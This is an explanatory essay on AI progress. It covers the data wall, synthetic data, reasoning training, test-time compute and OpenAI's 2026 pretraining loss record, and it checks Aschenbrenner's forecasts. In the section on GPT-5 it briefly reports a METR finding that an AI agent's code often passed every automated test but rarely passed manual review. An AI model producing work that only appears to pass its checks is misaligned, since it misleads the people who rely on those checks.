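Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. A developer can ask a model to rewrite web pages more clearly, to write textbook chapters, or to solve problems and keep only the correct solutions. Models can produce enough of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, three times the size of Llama 3's training set.

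Errors and omissions can build up when models are trained on text written by earlier models. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that includes it at the same rate writes 10,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents would not learn it, and neither would any later model trained only on the new model's output. Over several generations, rare material disappears and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call model collapse.

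Including the original human text in each generation's training data keeps rare material from being lost, but it doesn't add new information. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text, or making the synthetic text more varied, reduced the damage.

Checking a model's outputs can add new information to the training data. If a model attempts a mathematics problem 100 times and a program identifies the three correct solutions, those three show how to solve a problem the model usually gets wrong. Aschenbrenner's example is AlphaGo, which first imitated human Go players and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. The rules of Go determine who won, but no such rules exist for judging an essay. Villalobos and colleagues likewise found the evidence for this approach strongest in mathematics, programming and games. The same kind of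 checking supplies the training signal for reinforcement learning.

In Patel's 2023 dialogue, the Believer argued that a model only had to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it. The Skeptic replied that nobody had shown this working at the scale needed, and that confident researchers at AI companies had a financial interest in the answer.

The leading companies have disclosed too little to settle the argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel in 2023 that data would probably "not be a blocker", but declined to give details. Patel and Han wrote in September 2026 that the companies were obviously using synthetic data widely. They added that they had not tested whether it could enlarge a training set without hurting the model. Outsiders still do not know what share of a leading model's pretraining text was generated by other models, or how much that text helped.

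### Did the data wall slow pretraining in 2024 and 2025?

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data". Elon Musk soon made a similar claim. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both claims, arguing that the way models use data is becoming more dynamic and private. But Sutskever helped start the scaling era, and other evidence supports his claim.

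GPT-4.5 is the best example. By the hardware estimate, it used 12 times GPT-4's compute, but its benchmark scores matched those expected of a model with only three times as much. A balanced run of that size needs about 29 trillion tokens. According to Aschenbrenner, simple deduplication of Common Crawl leaves about 30 trillion, so OpenAI would have needed nearly all of it, including the low-quality text. Published training sets hardly grew in the same period, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly. One would expect all of this if companies had spare compute but no more good text to train on.

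Developers can repeat training data, which weakens this explanation. OpenAI could have made four passes through about 7 trillion good tokens, for a total of about 28 trillion. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that would have been as useful as training on 27 trillion fresh tokens. The difference is far too small to explain GPT-4.5's disappointing scores.

The companies' choice of model size also suggests that text was not in short supply. Developers overtrained smaller models, which cost less to run but use more text for the same training compute. They would hardly have done so if text had been their tightest constraint, since a developer short of text should train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. Compute for most of the best models also grew slowly in this period, as companies turned to post-training, and progress from pretraining slows when it receives little extra compute,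 however much text there is.

Pretraining sped up in 2026. Cotra and Denain date the change in OpenAI's loss record to February, and Raschka takes the record as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau. Growth of the web does not explain such a sudden change. A supporter of the data wall could still argue that OpenAI found a way past it, perhaps with synthetic data, and the record does not rule this out. Pachocki's measurements are on computer code, where synthetic data works best.

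More likely, scarce text raised the cost of pretraining in 2024 and 2025, while slow growth in compute and the shift to post-training caused most of the slowdown. The shortage should matter more from here on. Four passes through the 30 trillion tokens of deduplicated Common Crawl come to 120 trillion, enough for a balanced run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 200 times GPT-4's compute (2.3 OOMs more), near the lower end of what Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027. To reach the upper end, a company would need text from outside that archive, more synthetic data, or a more data-efficient training method.

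## Reasoning, tools and other gains made after pretraining

A shortage of text limits pretraining, but a company can still improve a model afterward by training it further, giving it tools, or letting it work longer on each question. Aschenbrenner called most such changes "unhobbling", meaning that they release ability the model already has, and left them out of his total of about five orders of magnitude (OOMs).

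### The gains Aschenbrenner listed

| Change | Size of the gain he cites |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Worth a model more than 100 times larger, judged by which answers people prefer |
| Chain of thought | Worth more than 10 times the compute on math and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding | From about 2% to 14–23% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software |
| Tools | No figure |
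| Longer context | From about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Further post-training of GPT-4 | From about 50% to 72% on MATH, the set of competition problems |

The figure for human ratings comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, in which people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Chain of thought means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Scaffolding is software that calls a model several times and combines the results. For example, one call might draft a plan, another write the code and a third look for mistakes. Tools include calculators, web browsers and programs that run code.

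Context is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could learn to translate a language with almost no presence on the internet when its prompt included a dictionary and a grammar book.

### Why these gains are hard to convert into OOMs

The size of an unhobbling gain depends on the test. Measured by human preference, training on ratings improves a model about as much as two orders of magnitude of scale, but OpenAI found that it barely changed GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exams. Chain of thought helps with long multiplication problems but hardly at all with recalling a country's capital.

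Some gains cannot be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute. A model without web access cannot report yesterday's election result, however large it is. Other gains overlap, so adding them up counts the same improvement twice. If chain of thought and a code interpreter each fix most of a model's arithmetic errors, using both together fixes only a few more than using either alone.

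The value of scaffolding also depends on the model. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks, while one with 99% accuracy per step finishes about 82%. The same scaffolding is nearly useless with the weaker model but valuable with the stronger one, so it makes little sense to credit the improvement to the software or the model alone.

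Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that one OOM of effective compute raises a model's results by about one standard deviation of human performance. The estimate is based partly on exams, where GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. We could then roughly count a post-training method that raises exam results by one standard deviation as one OOM of effective compute. Redwood Research acknowledges that the error bars are large, and the conversion would also differ from one exam to the next.

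### How reasoning training works

The largest post-training gain since Aschenbrenner's essay came from reasoning training, which the industry also calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times and writes out its reasoning. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
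3. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
6. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

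In a common version, the strength of the adjustment is simply:

weight of an attempt = its reward − average reward for the problem

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If attempts that include a double check succeed more often, double-checking becomes more common, and reasoning usually gets longer as a result.

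When all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would have a success in only 0.08% of batches of eight. Reasoning training therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally. This fits Pachocki's argument that the various methods used in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka adds that scaffolding, also called the harness, then lets a model apply the knowledge that post-training has made accessible.

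Reasoning training may do more than draw out ability a model already has. A model that learns to solve one set of problems may occasionally start to solve slightly harder ones, which developers can use in the next round of training. After many rounds, the model could solve problems well beyond those it could solve reliably at the start, as long as developers keep finding harder problems with checkable answers.

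Reasoning training also extracts little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, even for an attempt of 20,000 tokens. Longer tasks make this worse, since the model does more work for each reward.

### Trading training compute for thinking time

A company can also leave the model unchanged and use more test-time compute on each question. The model can write a longer chain of thought, or make many attempts and choose among them, as Google's Minerva did.

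Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far test-time compute can replace training. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. His programs followed AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, using the network to decide which look promising. More training produces a better network, and more test-time compute allows a larger search.

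Jones found that a fixed amount of compute bought predictably weaker play as the board got larger. He also found that programs could trade training compute against test-time compute without playing any worse. At the exchange rate Aschenbrenner used, all programs of equal strength satisfy:

log₁₀(training compute) + log₁₀(test-time compute) / 1.2 = constant

A program with a tenth of the training needs about 16 times (10^1.2) as much search to perform equally well. Aschenbrenner relied on this rate when he likened 10,000 times as much thinking, or millions of tokens per problem, to 1,000 times as much training.

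This requires the rate found in Hex to hold for language models over four orders of magnitude, and it requires a model to stay coherent over millions of tokens. A Hex program can check each line of play it explores, because the rules determine who has won at the end. A model drafting a legal argument has no such check and may use its extra tokens to elaborate a mistake.

Even if the trade works, it is not always worth making. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an answer of 500 tokens costs half a cent and one of 5 million tokens costs $50. That would be cheap for a month of an engineer's work but expensive for a recipe. The Hex rate also implies a best way to divide a budget. Raising test-time compute by 1.2% lets a company cut training compute by 1%, and at the lowest total cost these two changes are worth the same amount of money:

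0.012 × cost of answering = 0.01 × cost of training

The company should then spend about 83 cents on answering questions over a model's lifetime for every dollar it spends on training. If it made the model think 10,000 times longer and changed nothing else, its spending on answers would far exceed that ratio, unless it reserved the extra thinking for a small number of valuable questions.

### GPT-4o, o3 and a larger pretrained model

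OpenAI's first reasoning models made large gains. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o3 reached a rating of 2,727 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, equal to the 175th-best human competitor. GPT-4 had ranked in the bottom 5% there. o3 also scored 88% on GPQA's science questions and 25% on FrontierMath.

Comparing pretraining losses helps show where the improvement came from. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of the article in which Kaplan responded to OpenAI's loss record. Scores use the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

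| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run and a clearly lower loss, but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. On this index, then, reasoning training and longer answers raised the score about twice as much as the improvement in pretraining did. The effect was smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

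The table shows that the score can rise substantially with no change in pretraining. It does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra tokens, because the index does not penalize long answers.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from this that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Aschenbrenner's main chart, which leaves out unhobbling, would therefore have missed most of what improved OpenAI's models in the first years after his starting point.

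### Did reasoning change the trend?

For each of the three measures that sped up around 2024 (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), Epoch AI found that the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

That distinction matters for a forecast because a one-time gain raises the trend line without changing its slope, while a steeper slope means that models kept improving faster after the first jump. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope, but it also found that several smoothly accelerating curves fit each measure well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Test-time compute, reinforcement learning and written reasoning all increased within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

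WeirdML was the one measure that did not speed up. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts its results into task lengths and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months from 2023 to 2026. The individual results look more like a single jump. The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rose from 1.9 to 6.2 hours with o1-preview three months later. Over the next 17 months, to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every six and a half months. The estimates are very uncertain, especially for GPT-4, whose horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 51 minutes, but they show no sign of faster growth after reasoning models arrived.

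The dates also do not perfectly fit the idea that reasoning training caused the speedup. Epoch AI dates the speedup to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on the time horizon, where growth became 40% faster. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits the time horizon differently and dates its speedup to February or March 2024. OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September, and several models without built-in reasoning already fit the faster trend. With so few models, the estimated dates can easily be off by some months, but reasoning training may have strengthened a speedup that had already begun.

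The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI trend by company. The 2024 speedup appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Many people attributed the later speedup to the use of AI agents in research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, each company has had one speedup, and we should not expect another doubling from the same source. However, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the company scaled up reasoning training long after introducing it.

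### METR's hypothesis about output tokens

In early 2026, the pattern reversed. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, but the capability indexes showed no matching break. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. The ECI and METR's own index let models write as much as is useful, so both abilities raise the score, while pretraining loss measures only how well they predict text.

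Suppose, with invented figures, that before 2026 better prediction added 2 points a year to the index and better use of tokens added 12. If those contributions then changed to 10 and 4, the index would still rise by 14 points a year, even though prediction was improving five times as fast.

METR offers this as a possible explanation in one of its notes, which get less review than its research reports. The explanation also requires a coincidence, with one source of progress slowing down at about the time the other speeds up. One way to test it is to stop models from writing out any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. If METR is right, these scores should follow the loss curve more closely than the ECI does.

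### The objection that these are one-time gains

If the gains from using more tokens did slow in 2026, that is what critics of the steady-progress assumption would have predicted. They argue that reinforcement learning improved models so quickly because it started with very little compute. When post-training used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, a company could multiply post-training compute by 100 while only doubling the total cost of training. After that, it can scale up reinforcement learning only as fast as its whole training budget grows.

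Epoch AI cited an estimate that reinforcement learning compute could grow by three orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until it caught up with pretraining compute. If it then grew only as fast as total training compute, which grows fivefold a year, it would add 0.7 OOMs a year. If each OOM of reinforcement learning improves the model by the same amount, the yearly improvement from reinforcement learning would fall by about three-quarters.

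*METR time horizons now 10x year* uses this reasoning to forecast that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The best ECI score does not show a slowdown yet. It rose faster between August 2025 and November 2026 than its average since 2024. But pretraining also improved in that period, which could have hidden a decline in the gains from reinforcement learning.

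According to Toby Ord, the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than the models they were built on, but around 30 times as much to answer a question. When he plots performance against the number of tokens used, the original model falls only slightly below the reasoning model's trend line, so most of the benefit came from writing more. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that OpenAI also attributed most of the improvement in its o-series models to longer chains of thought.

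A company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. Ord points out that the leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so a 30-fold increase in running costs is a serious expense. Three such increases would make each answer 27,000 times as expensive as the original. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, cheaper chips would take about eight and a half years to offset one 30-fold increase, though smaller models with the same ability could shorten that considerably.

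Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that recent models' gains came from unsustainable spending on inference. A reader of the post suggested testing this directly by comparing how fast the cost of running a model on METR's tasks doubles with how fast its time horizon doubles.

For example, suppose a human expert costs $100 an hour and a model can do one-hour tasks for $10 each. A year later, a new model can do six-hour tasks. If each task costs $60, the model still costs a tenth as much as the expert, and the cost per task has risen only because the tasks are longer. If each task costs $600, the model costs as much as the expert, and another year of the same growth would make it far more expensive.

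This test is fairer than cost per question alone, because customers will pay more for six hours of work than for one. It also makes Ord's 30-fold figure less alarming, since his comparison holds the questions fixed and does not count the value of tasks the older model could not do. His argument still applies to ordinary questions, where a slightly better answer is rarely worth 30 times the price.

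### Which gains can recur

Training on human ratings turned a text predictor into a chatbot, a change that can only be made once. Asking a model to think step by step was also a one-time gain, since leading models now do so without being asked. Giving a model a browser or a code interpreter is a one-time step too, although training can keep improving how well the model uses them.

Context windows could still grow, and reasoning models don't yet fill the largest ones available. In 2025 these models mostly wrote 20,000 to 50,000 tokens on a problem, while some could accept a million. Using the full million tokens would increase test-time compute by at least 1.3 to 1.7 OOMs. If models learn to use such long chains of thought well, this is equivalent to about 1.1 to 1.4 OOMs of training compute at the Hex rate.

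After that, longer thinking has to become affordable. If a company keeps its spending per question constant and chips improve by 49% a year, it can add 0.17 OOM of test-time compute annually, equivalent to 0.14 OOM of training. This is much less than the full OOM of effective compute a year in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Companies can add test-time compute faster for tasks valuable enough to justify a higher price, including much of the research work he wanted to automate.

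Reinforcement learning can continue to add ability as long as total compute grows and developers find new problems with checkable answers. The rapid catch-up with pretraining was a one-time gain, and at the growth rates above, a company that started in 2024 would have finished it by the end of 2025. Forecasts for 2027 and later should therefore assume that reasoning training adds less each year than it did between GPT-4o and o3, with the gains concentrated in mathematics, programming and other work that a program can grade.

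## How the models after GPT-4 compared with the forecast

GPT-4 was 15 months old when Aschenbrenner published his essay, so every later model tests his extrapolation. GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4. At one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year, it should have covered almost two of the five OOMs in the second jump. It did so if the hardware estimate is right, since that estimate puts its training compute at 12 times GPT-4's, or 1.1 OOMs, and two years of better algorithms at his rate add about one more. Users were less impressed than would be expected from those figures.

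### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 on release

OpenAI's engineers judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on internal code that they had kept out of the training data. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, the engineers distrusted public benchmarks because the questions, or close variants, are often in large models' training data. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, so it was a success by the engineers' own measure.

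Customers compared GPT-4.5 with o1, which OpenAI had previewed five months earlier. GPT-4.5 scored about five points lower than o1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API that July.

People had expected more of GPT-5, partly because of its number. Many ChatGPT users complained when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The improvement was large for people who had been using GPT-4o, but smaller for those who had used o3, which came out four months before GPT-5 and already had much of the improvement.

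METR tested GPT-5 before its release and saw no slowdown. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggests that AI systems' ability to work on software by themselves may have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. The same report gives a reason customers might not have noticed. When METR gave an AI agent some real software tasks, its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

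Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became less confident of very early AGI after GPT-5, although he too found progress somewhat faster than its historical rate. He had thought that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning might produce a leap in 2025, such as a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months of progress at the 135 days per doubling that he measured for 2025. GPT-5 was therefore evidence against a leap above the trend, but many readers took it as evidence that the trend had ended. About six months later, METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours.

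The GPT-6 models were better received, though reviewers still found large gaps. GPT-6 Astra solved the only problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no AI had yet solved. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law, biology and trading. They ranked it first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

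### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. His aim, as Kaplan describes it, is for AI companies to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

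OpenAI tested every model after pretraining and before any post-training, on the same set of code from its own codebase, so any difference in loss should come from the models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the set is small.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released 33 months apart, have nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5, released between them, has a lower loss. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5, released more than a year after GPT-4.5, only matched it. Mowshowitz describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. An unreleased internal model does better still.

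| Model | Release | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Almost the same as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Almost the same as GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Similar to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Far below GPT-5.2 |

Cotra and Denain summarized the record for METR with two straight lines:

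before February 2026: loss falls by 0.022 a year

after February 2026: loss falls by 0.156 a year

The line after the bend is 7.1 times as steep as the line before it. The fitted loss for OpenAI's models fell by 0.066 in the three years before the bend, which lowers perplexity by about 6%. It fell by 0.117 in the nine months from February to November 2026, which lowers perplexity by 11%.

The factor of seven is less certain than the bend itself. According to Techkoll, METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Two joined lines have four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), which is a lot to estimate from about a dozen models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also have almost identical losses, so together they are close to a single measurement. METR left the internal model out of the fit.

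At the first line's slope of 0.022 a year, the loss should have fallen by 0.06 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it hardly changed. Much of that slope therefore probably comes from the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime. It also scaled up rapidly a few times, with computing capacity it had not been using for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend.

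The dates are consistent with this explanation. By outside estimates, the largest pretraining runs take three to four months. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, and gw guesses that the model responsible shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, there were five to six months between Spud and the next large pretrained model, enough time for another run. He doesn't claim to have proved any of this, but considers it the best explanation so far.

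If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either line:

(0.066 + 0.117) / 3.75 years ≈ 0.049 a year

That is about twice the early rate and a third of the recent one. The next few models will help test whether OpenAI was only catching up. If so, the yearly fall in loss should slow toward 0.05 once the backlog is gone. If the pace of research itself has changed, the loss should keep falling by 0.156 a year or more.

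Larger runs probably contributed, but they are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart doesn't include training compute, so we can only make a rough estimate. GPT-4.5 used about 12 times GPT-4's compute, and its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, each tenfold increase bought a reduction of about 0.026:

0.117 / 0.026 = 4.5 OOMs

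Scale alone would then require a run of about 6.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, three times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. But GPT-4.5 may have been a poor use of compute. If a well-run project gets twice as much improvement from each OOM, the run would need 2.25 OOMs more compute than GPT-4, or 180 times as much. A data center the size of Colossus 2 could finish that run in about two and a half months. Scale could therefore account for most of the drop only if each OOM now yields about twice as much improvement as it did with GPT-4.5, which would be an improvement in method.

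Better algorithms and better data could make up the difference, and gw's backlog would be mostly these. One possible change is to the share of code in the training mix, which Raschka mentions as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. This matters for reading the chart because OpenAI measures loss on code, so training on more or better code would lower the loss even if the models became no better at predicting other text. The models would have improved, but more narrowly than the word "intelligence" in the title of Pachocki's article suggests.

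Help from AI systems is the explanation with the largest consequences, because such help could grow as the models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a METR investigation as showing that progress at Anthropic has already doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. At OpenAI, a bend in February 2026 is rather early for AI help to be the main cause. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, expects better algorithms to take longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training, and guesses at three to six months. If so, the help must have come from the models of autumn 2025 or earlier, and METR had found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. AI may still have contributed to the later points on the steep line. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's investigation mentioned hiring,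 and one of them called it the biggest factor.

A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the record. OpenAI switched from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 900. If the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new one cuts it into 970 tokens and the total error stays at 900, the loss rises to 0.93, although the model predicts the file equally well.

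Such an error would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Adding 0.027 back to the early fall of 0.066 would raise the early slope to 0.031 a year and reduce the speedup from seven times to five. But the tokenizer switch came in May 2024, almost two years before the bend, so it could have made the bend look sharper but couldn't have created it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

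Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible. A small test set makes an artifact more likely, especially if its code is unusual. For example, if much of the code uses libraries from 2025, models trained on more recent text would have a sudden advantage. Newer models would also have an advantage if their training data included some of the test code or something very similar. A second test set of ordinary prose or another company's code would show whether the bend appears elsewhere.

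Catching up is the best supported of these explanations because it accounts for both the flat years and the sudden drop, and is consistent with what OpenAI's president said. It includes larger runs and better methods. OpenAI's record alone provides little evidence for or against a large contribution from AI-assisted research.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time, on December 4, 2026, in reply to Pachocki. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

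The levels of the two curves are not comparable because the companies used different test data. The same model could have a loss of 0.6 on boilerplate code and 2.0 on a technical discussion. The yearly falls are not directly comparable either, since it may be easier to remove 0.1 from a loss of 2.0 than from one of 0.6.

Dividing the recent yearly fall in a company's loss by its earlier yearly fall shows how much the company sped up, but a slow start makes this ratio larger. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year at first and later by 0.156 a year, a sevenfold speedup. If it had fallen by 0.05 a year at first, the same later rate would have been a threefold speedup.

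Anthropic's curve has no sharp bend, which fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up. A company that had kept improving its pretraining would have had no backlog of improvements to release. If help from AI were the main cause of OpenAI's bend, we might expect one at least as clear at Anthropic, where outside investigators have the best evidence of such help. The comparison is weak because it uses only one curve from each company, based on different data, but it favors gw's account.

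### A steady total from changing sources

The loss record matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast because we can compare it with the growth in overall ability. The table does this for two periods at OpenAI. The gains in ability are only roughly comparable between periods because the first uses Anthropic's version of the ECI and the second uses Epoch AI's. The change in loss for the second period comes from METR's fitted lines.

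| | GPT-4o to o3 | GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 11 months | 15 months |
| Change in pretraining loss | −0.002 | About −0.13 |
| Gain on the index | 22 points | About 24 points |
| Gain per year | 24 points | 19 points |

In the first period, ability rose quickly, mostly because of reasoning training, with almost no improvement in prediction. Prediction improved about 60 times as much in the second period, when pretraining contributed a large part of the gain in ability, but ability rose at a similar or slightly lower rate. Someone who saw only the index would have wrongly concluded that one process was at work, because a fairly straight line fits both periods.

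Overall progress may plausibly be steadier than progress from any one method, because a company can move its researchers and chips to whatever currently gives the best return. OpenAI put its effort into reasoning while that was cheap to scale, and pretraining did not advance. When the easy gains from reasoning dwindled, a larger pretraining run offered more. The gains from each method then rise and level off while overall progress continues, much as chipmakers kept Moore's law going through a series of manufacturing techniques.

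dprkay suggests that part of the steadiness may also come from the index. ECI scores could be biased toward straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train models with benchmarks in mind. nostalgebraist found separate speedups at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the line is not straight for every company. For Anthropic, dprkay gets a good fit to METR's chart with a one-time jump when the company introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. He says the error bars are wide enough that all of this could be noise.

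Aschenbrenner's trend line proved more accurate than his account of what was driving it, because most of the early gains came from unhobbling, which he had left off his main chart. That makes the line less safe to extend. It stayed steady because a new source of progress was ready when an old one slowed, and the line doesn't indicate what the next source will be or whether there will be one.

### Aschenbrenner's predictions so far

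*Situational Awareness* contains several claims specific enough to check.

| Prediction (June 2024) | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster equal to about a million H100 chips by around 2026 | Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million | Correct |
| Models master GPQA, the PhD-level science test, in "the next generation or two" | o3 scored 88%, compared with about 60% for the best model when he wrote | Correct |
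| Longer reasoning becomes a major source of progress | OpenAI previewed o1 three months later | Correct |
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True of most exams and much programming, but uneven at real work | Partly correct |
| Training compute 2 to 3 OOMs above GPT-4's by the end of 2027 | The largest known run is 1.4 OOMs above | Open |
| A "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027 | The best model completes 41% of a set of freelance projects | Open |

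The first three are good forecasts, and the one about GPQA came true within months. They are also the easier kind of forecast, because clusters follow from investment plans that were partly visible in 2024, and a program can check the answers to exam questions.

The last prediction matters most, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to testing it directly. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

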